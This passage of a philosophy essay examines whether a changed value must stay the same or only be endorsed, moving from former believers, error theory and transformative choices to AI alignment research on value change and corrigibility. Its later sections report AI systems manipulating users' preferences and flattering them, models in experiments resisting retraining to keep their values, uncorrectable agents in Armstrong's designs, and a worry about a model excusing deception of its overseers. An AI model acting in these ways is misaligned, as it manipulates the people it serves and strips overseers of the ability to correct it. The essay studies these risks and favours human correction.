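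Whether the return to earlier feelings recovers a value depends on what he cared about as a believer. If he cared about kindness for its own sake and thought that God's will explained why it is good, he still has the value when he gives up the explanation. Arbital compares this to retracing one's steps after following a garden path. But if he cared about obedience to God for its own sake, he has lost that value, and the one he recovers dates from before his faith. To find out which he cared about, a friend could have asked him, while he still believed, whether he would want to be cruel if God commanded it.

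Arbital's aliens were born with their faith in the Hive Queen, so they have no earlier values to return to. A person raised in a religion from early childhood may be in a similar position.

Going back can also discard too much. Babies are not born believing that all thinking beings should have rights. Arbital suggests that people may have come to believe this partly through factual mistakes, such as the belief that God created all human souls equal, and notes that Christian theology seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery. A man who kept only the feelings he had before he learned any doctrine might lose his opposition to slavery along with his faith. But Arbital also considers the argument that most explicit moral theories today are incoherent or evil, in which case preserving them all would be a mistake.

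Arbital leaves open whether to keep a moral theory unless that requires an enormous stretch, to distrust theories that people reached by fragile reasoning, or to keep only the feelings that came before any theory. One suggestion is to let a single person see where the different policies lead and reject any result that horrifies them. But ancient Greeks might have been horrified to see that people would later have so little admiration for a glorious death in battle.

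If someone came to hold a value because of a false belief, he therefore has a reason to reconsider the value, but not always a reason to drop it. If the former believer still cares about equality when he considers it without the doctrine of souls, he has kept the value and replaced his reason for it.

### What moral error theorists do next

*Moral error theorists* think that everyone who makes moral judgements is in a position rather like the believer's. They hold that such judgements are false because they imply that there are objective moral demands, and there are none. Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, asks how a person should live after accepting this. He imagines Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending the theory when his friend Rachel sees a news report about a serial killer. She says it is awful and asks whether he agrees.

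Lutz compares four answers, and argues that each has a cost.

| Answer | What Errol does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | He believes in everyday life that murder is wrong and disbelieves it in the seminar room. | He holds contradictory beliefs. |
| Abolition | He gives up moral beliefs, moral talk and acting on moral grounds. | He alienates Rachel and loses a check on his conduct. |
| Fiction | He plays along with the claim that murder is wrong, as with a story. | Either the story does not restrain him or he deceives himself. |
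| Substitution | He says that murder is wrong and means, for example, that he disapproves of it. | Rachel misunderstands him. |

Jonas Olson defends conservation, Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner defend abolition, and Richard Joyce defends fiction. Lutz argues against Joyce that even the keenest reader of Sherlock Holmes does not run to Baker Street to warn Holmes about Moriarty. If Errol refrains from stealing only because of the moral story, he is treating the story as true.

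Lutz prefers substitution. He distinguishes a concept's essential commitments from its negotiable ones. If a being had all of God's essential attributes but had never given Moses the Ten Commandments, we should say that God exists and did not do one thing people believed he did. But a being who was not perfectly good would not be God. Similarly, it may be essential to moral reasons that they apply to us whatever we want. If nothing has this feature, Lutz proposes that we drop the requirement and use moral language for whatever satisfies the remaining commitments, which make up what he calls the *salvaged concept*.

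Railton's redefinition of "good" is similar, but people who offer such reforming definitions think they are still talking about morality. Lutz admits that he is not, but thinks the salvaged concept is close enough. Two people could therefore adopt the same new concept, with one calling it a reinterpretation and the other a replacement, and disagree only about whether the commitment they dropped had been essential to the old one.

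But Errol does not tell Rachel about the replacement. Lutz defends him with the example of Steve and Rhonda, who are on a scavenger hunt for figures with four equal sides. Rhonda cannot tell a rhombus from a square, so Steve points to a rhombus and calls it a square. This works because neither of them cares about the angles. Errol's "yes" works in the same way if Rachel only wants to know whether he shares her revulsion. If she is asking whether the killer's acts would be wrong whatever anyone felt about them, his answer misleads her, and Lutz thinks he should then argue for the error theory instead.

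Errol may not have replaced a value. Murder horrified him before he wrote his dissertation and still does, and Lutz wants an answer that lets Errol take this conviction seriously. The change is in his belief about the conviction's status. Only someone who had cared about doing what is objectively right, under that description, would need something new to care about.

Since Lutz cannot appeal to moral reasons, he recommends substitution as a means to goals that most people have, such as holding true beliefs and getting along with friends. *The Goal Problem in the 'Now What' Problem* objects that arguments of this kind face a dilemma. Once the goals are described in enough detail for the recommendation to follow, they are probably no longer goals that normal people have. For example, Rachel might prefer an awkward silence to a friend who uses her words in a private sense.

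Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge consider a more radical error, in which all judgements about what we should do are false, including practical ones. They recommend *revolutionary expressivism*, in which people would start using these judgements to express attitudes that are neither true nor false, such as desires. But if every "should" is false, so is the claim that we should make this change. According to Svoboda's *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists* (2015), Köhler and Ridge reply that their "should" is about function. The new language would do the same jobs as the old one, such as helping people deliberate and coordinate.

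Köhler and Ridge then need a reason to want those jobs done. They propose to work out which replacement would do the jobs best, and then use that replacement to argue that the jobs are worth doing. They concede that this is circular but call it harmless, because every rival except abolition also assumes that the jobs are worth doing. Their argument shares a weakness with later endorsement, since people would approve of the change in terms that the change had given them. Svoboda avoids the circle by supposing that only moral judgements are false. He can then recommend expressivism about morality on ordinary practical grounds, which people accept both before and after the change.

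### Revising free will or replacing it

A similar dispute concerns someone who values free choice and becomes convinced that every choice has earlier causes. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that many of us imagine free will as a power that we probably do not have. He proposes to revise the idea so that free will is the ability to recognise moral considerations and govern our conduct by them. On his account, praise and blame are justified because they help us develop this ability. Perhaps "free will" referred to this ability all along and people had false beliefs about it. If it did not, his proposal applies the term to something new.

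Shaun Nichols doubts that the question has a single answer. In *Bound* (2015), he argues that we follow more than one convention about what words refer to. Medieval writers described the catoblepas, a bull-like beast whose heavy head always hung down, and their descriptions may come from sightings of wildebeest. We can say there was never any such animal, or that the catoblepas turned out to be the wildebeest. Nichols thinks we have similar discretion about free will and can let practical considerations guide what we say. This resembles the indeterminate reference that Field found in "mass".

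The choice of words matters less to someone who wants to know whether she still has what she valued. Suppose a surgeon is proud of having chosen medicine against her parents' wishes. If she is proud of having followed her own judgement, free will as Vargas describes it includes everything she wanted. But if she is proud of having been the ultimate source of her choice, with nothing in her upbringing to explain it, she has lost something. If she comes to be proud of her good judgement instead, she has replaced her value, even if everyone still calls what she values freedom.

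### Values that nobody can assess beforehand

The surgeon understands both things she might be proud of, but L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses people who do not understand the value they may acquire. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches us something we could not have learned without it, as tasting an unfamiliar fruit does. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what we value. Paul imagines a person who has the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it and say they love it, but they are vampires now, and she cannot imagine what their lives are like. Paul thinks becoming a parent for the first time can be transformative in both ways.

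Such a person could rely on statistics. Suppose two thirds of people like her come to value the new life at 18 and the rest at 0, which gives an average of 12. Paul objects that someone who makes a major decision this way sets aside her own view of what matters to her. Paul suggests that we choose or decline such experiences according to whether we want to discover who we would become. But a person can be curious about a life that she has good reason to avoid.

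Later approval is also a poor guide here, since the new values may have produced it. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Sunstein raised this problem for nudges. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus that will very probably cause any child she conceives now to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait, but this is no reason to conceive now.

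Cheragh has the opposite problem, because she will disapprove of whichever choice she makes. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise so much that she will be disappointed with it and wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and wish she had written it.

Pettigrew proposes that a person should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves and choose by a weighted average of their values. He does not average their beliefs in the same way. All the selves want true beliefs, so the present self can use the best evidence it has, whereas they have no such shared aim in what they value. If we leave out past selves, the rule is

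score = (weight of present values × present score) + (weight of later values × later score),

where the two weights add up to 1. Suppose that option A suits a person's present values and option B suits the values she will have later.

| Option | Score by present values | Score by later values | Average with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Average with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
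| B | 4 | 12 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

She should choose B with the first pair of weights and A with the second. The options tie when her present values have a weight of 0.625. The result also depends on whether both sets of values can be measured on one scale. If we doubled the later scores to 4 and 24, B would win by 10 to 8.2 even with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on the weights we give our past, present and future selves, but he gives a reason against making them equal. Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She scores police work at 2 and conservation at 6 on her past and present values. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will score her job at 18, while conservation would leave her values unchanged. With equal weights, police work averages about 7.3 and conservation 6. By the same arithmetic,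 someone in an oppressive society might do better to learn to like the oppression than to fight it. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and says we accuse people who do it in milder cases of having "sold out".

He therefore suggests that a self should usually get less weight the further its values are from the present ones. Aneri should join the police only if her future self has a weight above one quarter. This also prevents a later self from getting its way by wanting something more intensely. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that at retirement he would rather leave the money to his children. The more extreme his later preference is, the further it is from his present values, and the less weight it gets.

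A rule that gives a self less weight the further its values are from our current ones ignores whether those values are better, so a bigot would have to give little weight to the decent person he might become. Pettigrew allows that we might give no weight at all to selves with impermissible values, but we would first have to judge which values are impermissible.

The rule can also give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl, Sophie, when his later values will depend on what he learns about whether she is an introvert. If he describes the outcomes only as adopting and not adopting, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he includes her temperament and uses equal weights, adopting scores 0 and not adopting scores 1. His remedy is to describe everything that any of his selves would ever care about. Someone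 considering a transformative experience may be unable to do this, because she does not yet know what she would come to care about.

### What the three views imply

People who think endorsement is enough can accept any replacement that the agent approves of with her critical abilities intact. This covers the lawyer, the actor and the merged agents, as well as the soldier who wants to lose his pity, unless they can say that better reflection would change his mind. They cannot rely on later approval for Cheragh, who will have regrets whatever she does, or for the former believer, who could settle into any of his three responses. Both have to decide from their present point of view. Pettigrew's rule doesn't remove this difficulty, since the person choosing still has to approve of the weights.

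A strict defender of the original value would have to forbid the father to stop loving his children for even an hour to save their lives, which hardly anyone could accept. If the defender asks only that a change serve the old value, the father may take the drug and the agents may merge on terms that protect warmth. The actor may not change, because caring about the plays does nothing for his love of applause. In the example with options A and B, only present values count, so A wins by 10 to 4. The former believer is the most awkward case, because the strict view seems to favour despair. Its defenders can say that his original value was the kindness underlying his theory, provided that he had cared about kindness for its own sake.

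The merged agents are an easy case for people who care most about continuity, because each agent still cares about what it wanted before. The actor keeps less of his old value, but his new one is connected to his earlier intention, as an aspiring music lover's is. People who prioritize continuity would probably prefer the former believer to return to feelings he kept throughout his years of faith rather than feelings he last had at six. They can also accept Pettigrew's suggestion that weight should fall with distance. The lawyer is a harder case because her love for her daughter has little in common with her love of winning cases, and she never set out to acquire it. If they agree that nothing went wrong when she changed, they need a reason other than continuity.

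## Whether AI alignment needs sameness as well as endorsement

Nobody set out to turn the lawyer into a devoted mother. If a company had done it because mothers buy more of its products, people would think less well of the change, even if she approved of it just as warmly. *AI alignment* is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what the people it serves value. It has to deal with two kinds of change, since a system may change its users' values and its developers may change the system's own values when they retrain it. A person has some authority to approve of a change in her own values, but a system's approval of a change in its own values gives the people who depend on it very little assurance.

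### People whose values change

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that alignment can fail people in two ways when their values can change. A system may cause a change illegitimately, or it may prevent a legitimate one. Her argument, which also appears in a 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, has three premises: human values are malleable, only some changes in them are legitimate, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect those changes.

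Ammann uses "legitimate" to describe how a change came about. She takes the word from political philosophy, where people can call a government legitimate because of how it gained and uses power, even if they dislike its laws. She avoids judging the new value itself because a change of value also changes the standard a person would judge it by.

Her main example is two people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes off at a concert, but his friend adores the music and he suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it.

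Daniel and Elsa end up with the same new value, neither had it before, and both presumably approve of it now. So neither later endorsement nor sameness of value can explain why Elsa's case is worse. Ammann's explanation is *self-determination*, which depends on how much the person directs the process and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, while the cult's methods took that ability away from Elsa.

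Many changes that AI systems cause will fall between these two. Ammann describes Finley, who had no particular feelings about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, kept showing them videos about it. Finley did not seek out the change, and the company's interest in holding Finley's attention helped produce it, but Finley could have closed the page. Ammann thinks the case has features of both kinds. She offers her criterion as a starting point and would like to test it against parenting and education.

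One reader of Ammann's posts objected that a person might approve of a change, both now and if fully informed, even though nobody could interrupt it once it had begun. He compared it to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. By Ammann's criterion, the change would come about wrongly despite this approval. Ammann found this somewhat persuasive, but replied that there may be several idealised selves rather than one, and that we can't consult them anyway. She also accepted that her criterion rules out some good changes, such as pressing a button that makes everyone peaceful.

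Someone who steps onto the bridge knowing that she can't turn back, though, has directed the change at the point where it mattered, much as the young Russian did when he asked for his wife's promise. The people whom the button would make peaceful make no such decision. Ammann could therefore count an informed decision to begin as self-determination and still refuse to press the button.

The other kind of failure, in which values stay the same, is easier to overlook. Suppose a firm has an AI system sort job applications by the firm's present criteria. A human reader might have realised from an unusual candidate that the firm wanted something it had never thought to ask for. The system discards that candidate, so the firm never finds this out. Ammann also imagines George asking an assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant works only from what he already likes, it fails him even though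 he keeps and endorses all his old values, because he may never discover something he could have come to love.

### Which preferences to serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, a system acts, the world changes, and a fixed *reward function* scores that step to represent the person's preferences. They instead let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. The same person can then score the same step differently at different times, so somebody has to decide which scores the system should try to raise.

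Suppose a streaming service can leave a viewer's tastes alone or shift them. By his current tastes, leaving them alone scores 10 and shifting them scores 2. By the tastes he would have after the shift, shifting them scores 15. If the service aims to satisfy his initial preferences, it will leave his tastes alone. If it aims to satisfy his final preferences, it will shift them, because he would rate the result 15 after the shift and only 10 without it.

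If the service instead serves whatever he prefers at each moment, whether it shifts his tastes depends on how long the shift takes and how many evenings are counted. Suppose it adds up the scores for ten evenings, weighting each equally. Each evening scores 1 if the service leaves his tastes alone, for a total of 10. If it tries to shift them, each evening scores 0.2 until his tastes change and 1.5 afterward. When the shift takes three evenings, the total is (3 × 0.2) + (7 × 1.5), or 11.1, so the service shifts his tastes. When it takes four, the total is only 9.8, so the service leaves them alone. Over twenty evenings, however, even the four-evening shift totals 24.8, compared with 20 for leaving his tastes alone.

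A service that plans further ahead will therefore benefit from more kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than any the system could obtain without it, a system that serves the person's preferences at each moment will bring the change about, provided that it plans far enough ahead. Planning only for the short term is not safe either. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the viewer's trust later, and only a system that looks ahead will take that loss into account.

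Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a weakness in each. The middle column below applies each target to the viewer, assuming his tastes would have stayed the same without the service.

| What the system serves | What it does to the viewer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Leaves his tastes alone | It can hold him to preferences he would have outgrown. |
| Preferences at each moment | Shifts them if the shift is quick enough | It gains by making him easier to please. |
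| Final preferences | Shifts them | Any influence he ends up approving of counts as success. |
| The preferences he would have had without it | Leaves them alone | It cannot help him to improve on these. |
| Preferences at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leaves them alone | It may be able to do almost nothing. |
| Preferences at the next step only | Leaves them alone | It ignores later costs, as with clickbait. |
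| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set. |
| Only what every set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves them alone | Often only inaction qualifies. |

Some of these targets resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly serve the preferences users have at each moment. Developers of language models commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Carroll and colleagues compare this method to serving final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it. They suggest this may help explain why models flatter their users.

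A system can destroy a person's initial preferences in the course of serving them. This is a problem for the first row of the table, which someone might favour because they think the original value must persist. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. He does not act on this ambition until his AI assistant motivates him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

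Serving initial preferences can also preserve a value that the person would be better off without. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would make him a believer. If Bob already believes them when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and if he drifts away it will draw him back. Asking him again every year might not help, because a believer will ask to see more conspiracy theories.

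We can't tell from the scores alone which changes are objectionable. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence seems welcome. Likewise, the viewer's scores could be 10, 2 and 15 whether the service got him hooked on televised quarrels or taught him to love silent films. He replaces his old taste in both versions, so asking whether the value stayed the same would not distinguish them either.

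The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, *ParetoUD*. It lets a system act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the permitted courses of action, the system picks one that it could not improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. Shifting the viewer's tastes fails because it scores 2 under his old tastes, while doing nothing scores 10. Recommending a film he would enjoy more with either set of tastes would pass.

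This form of endorsement is demanding because it requires approval from every standpoint the person could reach, so a bigot's present outlook could again be enough to block an improvement. The requirement could even block learning, because Carroll and colleagues include beliefs, emotions and preferences in the state of mind that determines a person's scores. Before reading the pamphlet, the magistrate would rate a future with fewer debtors in prison as a loss, so ParetoUD would forbid giving him the pamphlet.

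### Work since 2024

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. Relying on preferences makes it hard even to ask whether someone still holds the same value. If a care home resident starts choosing the library over the garden, a system that records only her choices cannot determine whether her values have changed or a sore hip is keeping her indoors.

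*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalised assistants also have the problem of fixed targets, since they treat the preferences they currently infer for a user as the target. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses what a developer should do when people's moral judgements shift from one occasion to the next. Some shifts are legitimate, as when people form clearer preferences by thinking about a problem, and for these the paper suggests giving later answers more weight. Others are noise, and a noise-resistant method would suit them better. To choose between the two methods, the developer has to know what caused the shift, and cannot tell this from the answers alone.

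Researchers have begun to look for illegitimate value changes in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives instructions for distinguishing an AI's distortion of a user's values from the user's legitimate development of them. Signs of distortion include the user later saying she felt "talked into" a moral position, or adopting the AI's moral framing wholesale and afterwards rejecting it. The instructions also require explicit evidence that the AI's words or actions caused the change. These are sensible precautions against false alarms, but they find only people who have become unhappy with the change. If a chatbot had done to Elsa what the cult did, and she had remained delighted with jazz, her conversations would contain no such sign.

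In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) require more than a person's later approval. They want a system to improve her well-being within several limits. One is that, judging by her preferences at the end, she should not wish that things had gone otherwise. Another is that the system may move her preferences only so far from where they would have gone under a baseline such as minimal intervention. The system must also not make her factual beliefs less accurate.

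Suppose the viewer now picks documentaries on 80% of evenings. On his own he would drift to 70%, but the service could bring him to 20%, and he would be pleased. If the limit on influence is 30 percentage points, the service may not do this, because the gap between 70% and 20% is 50 points. The limit is measured from where he would have gone on his own, so he may lose any amount of his old taste as long as the service doesn't cause the loss. Kanwal and Tran's limit therefore differs from a requirement of sameness, although it blocks some of the same changes.

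Such a limit applies equally to good and bad influence. A gambler who keeps losing his wages might differ by the same 50 points from one whom the system has helped to stop. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing habits involve addiction, discrimination or violence, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead. Choosing the right baseline for each person again depends on a view about which changes are good.

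### A system whose own values change

Suppose a system that runs a care home values letting the residents live as they choose, but after an update it values keeping them safe instead. It approves of the update because, by its new value, it had been allowing absurd risks. It would have approved of almost any other update too, and its approval does nothing for Mr Hughes, who likes to fry his own breakfast and now finds the kitchen locked.

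The developers need to be able to replace a value the system learned by mistake, though Mr Hughes might conclude that it should have kept its original value. Suppose they had meant it to respect the residents' choices, but it had learned to avoid complaints. For years the two values led to the same conduct. Then a resident too timid to complain went without her walks for a month. Keeping the value strictly the same would preserve this mistake.

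A system that guarded its goals would resist attempts to change them, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave, and researchers have seen some trained language models act in experiments to keep the values that training gave them. Developers may therefore want a system that does not insist on keeping the same values, and they may not want to wait for it to endorse a change.

### Agents indifferent to a change of value

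Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, tried to design agents that learn their values from people without interfering with the learning. He illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment called Cake or Death. An agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask its programmers which is right, and it will believe whatever they say.

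If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If it asks, it has a 50% chance of baking one cake and a 50% chance of causing three deaths. The value of asking depends on which of its values it uses to judge these results.

| Choice | Judged by its present, divided values | Judged by the values it would have when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Don't ask | 1.5 | 1.5 |

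The AI avoids asking if it judges the outcomes by its present values, because the cake is then worth 0.5 and the three deaths 1.5, an average of 1. It asks if it uses the values it would have after hearing the answer, because the outcomes are then worth 1 and 3, an average of 2.

An agent that judges by its future values can still have a motive to interfere. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking them would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking would still be worth 1.5, so it would rather not ask. Armstrong proposes requiring that none of the agent's actions can change how likely it expects to find each value correct, whatever else turns out to be true. If the agent can foresee that the answer will be cake, it must then favour cake already, so it gains nothing by not asking. He was unsure how to build such an agent.

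In a general sense this agent keeps one value throughout, as the magistrate did if he always cared about doing what was right, whatever that turned out to be. Armstrong's second design involves outright replacement. An agent follows one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to follow another, v. When the signal comes, the agent's utility becomes

v − (expected v if the change happens) + (expected u if the change does not happen),

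plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The last term compensates the agent for what it gives up, and the subtraction removes what it would gain.

In the earlier example, the agent expected 100 units of warmth if it kept valuing warmth and 500 units of light if it switched to valuing light, and it refused to switch. With Armstrong's correction, its utility after the switch is light − 500 + 100, which it expects to be 100. It expects the same utility if it doesn't switch, so it has no reason to prevent the signal or to bring it about. After the switch, the added and subtracted numbers stay the same whatever it does, so it pursues light as fully as if it had never valued warmth.

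This agent neither keeps its value nor endorses losing it. If developers could build it, they could correct a mistaken value without needing sameness or the agent's approval. But Armstrong describes several problems with indifference. Before the switch, the agent would smash every lamp in the world for slightly more warmth, even if it knew it would soon care only about light. It has no motive to protect the equipment its developers use to correct it, and it might build other agents that nobody can correct.

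Armstrong also wants the agent to resist illegitimate changes to its values and to be indifferent only to the changes its program prescribes. Someone has to specify which changes are legitimate, so his design needs an answer to the question Ammann asks about people. He adds that making the agent arrive at good values in the end is a much bigger part of the problem.

### What developers ask of their models

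Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, does not ask for indifference. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. Amanda Askell is its primary author, and significant parts are by Carlsmith, who wrote about idealised values. The document explains its rules because Anthropic wants Claude to understand the reasons for them and ideally to agree.

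But accepting correction does not depend on that agreement. During the current period of AI development, the constitution places "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI" above Claude's other ethical commitments. Because training is imperfect, a model could have harmful values or mistaken views, and Anthropic says people must be able to find and correct them. It wants Claude to respect this oversight even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. It adds that a good person in Claude's position would do the same, and that this does not mean blind obedience to anyone, including Anthropic.

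The constitution does not require Claude's values to stay the same either. Anthropic says that by good values it doesn't mean a fixed set of correct ones, and it expects to revise the document, parts of which may look "deeply wrong in retrospect". But Claude's disposition not to undermine correction does have to last from one correction to the next. If a round of training removed it, the developers might have no further chance to put things right. Anthropic asks Claude to keep this priority during the current period, not forever.

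A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, an online discussion of the document, worried that a model with its own ethical outlook can excuse almost anything. If staff caught Claude deceiving them, it could give a complicated ethical justification. Some of them would believe it, and the company might never conclude that its training had gone wrong. This worry is serious because people can also defend views they never held, as the participants with reversed survey answers did. A model's fluent endorsement of its own conduct could therefore make a change in its values harder to notice. Anthropic's ranking partly addresses this, since under it Claude should not undermine oversight however good its reasons seem, but the ranking helps only if training instils it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

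OpenAI raises a different concern in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses the company's document on how its models should behave. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A developer's approval of a model's values also doesn't replace the approval of the people who use the model.

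### Where sameness might do what endorsement cannot

Sameness might still be needed in some circumstances, most obviously when the original value was right. Suppose the care-home system had learned to respect the residents' choices, and the developers had spent two years testing it. If its value is the same after an update, those tests still count in its favour. Otherwise, the developers have to start testing again, even if the system approves of the new value.

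But an update can replace a right value with a better one. For example, the system might come to care also about whether residents understand what they are choosing. Its value would be somewhat different, and Mr Hughes would have no complaint. So when a system starts with a right value, keeping the same value is reassuring but not necessary.

The tests may also fail to cover the cases that matter later. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change what words such as "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice by changing the world, and that new preference data will not solve this if people state their preferences in the old terms. Suppose the residents start using personal AI assistants to order their meals. When Mr Hughes's assistant asks for porridge, it is unclear whether he has chosen porridge. The developers never tested this because nobody had an assistant then, just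 as the villagers had never had chillies without a fire. There may be no fact about which answer keeps the system's old value, and the developers would do better to ask Mr Hughes.

If a change of value is endorsed by someone other than the people the system serves, those people's endorsement is needed, but the value does not have to stay the same. The system's approval is no use to the residents, and the developers' approval may not be much better. But the residents can examine the new value themselves, and if they approve of it, they need not care whether it is the same as the old one.

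However, we cannot ask everyone for their approval. Mrs Okafor no longer speaks, but ten years ago she wrote a letter saying how she wanted her care home to treat her. A system that still cares about following the letter gives her protection that nobody's present approval can replace. But suppose the letter also says that her daughter must never visit. She wrote that part during a quarrel, and the two made up long before she fell ill. A niece who knew them both would be a better guide than a system that has kept its value of obeying the letter. The old value matters here as evidence of what Mrs Okafor would want, and other evidence can outweigh it.

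The third circumstance is that the endorser's own judgement has changed. Elsa judges her love of jazz with a mind that the cult has altered, and the system that values safety judges its update by the standard the update gave it. Comparing the new value with a record of the old one can reveal a change that their approval conceals. But Daniel's judgement of music has changed too, so the comparison would flag him as well. He differs from Elsa in how his judgement changed. Elsa's sister, who never joined the cult, can see how Elsa's judgement changed without deciding whether Elsa's value is the same as any she had before.

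The case for sameness is stronger if no such sister exists. Suppose everyone in a town has relied on the same AI assistant for twenty years, and it has gradually changed what they all care about. They approve of the result, and nobody with unchanged values is left to check them. An old diary or survey would at least show that the town's values had changed. But it would not show whether the change was for the worse, and the townspeople would have to decide that using judgement the assistant had shaped.

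Developers don't know for certain that a system's original value is right, so they have to compare risks. Suppose the care-home system's value has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose also that this chance would fall to 50% if the system could change its value whenever it approved of the change, and rise to 95% if the value could change only when the developers and residents agreed on a correction. With figures like these, keeping the value the same is better than relying on the system's endorsement, but worse than letting informed people correct it. If the system had influenced those people so much that their corrections were right only 80% of the time, it would be safer to leave the value as it was.
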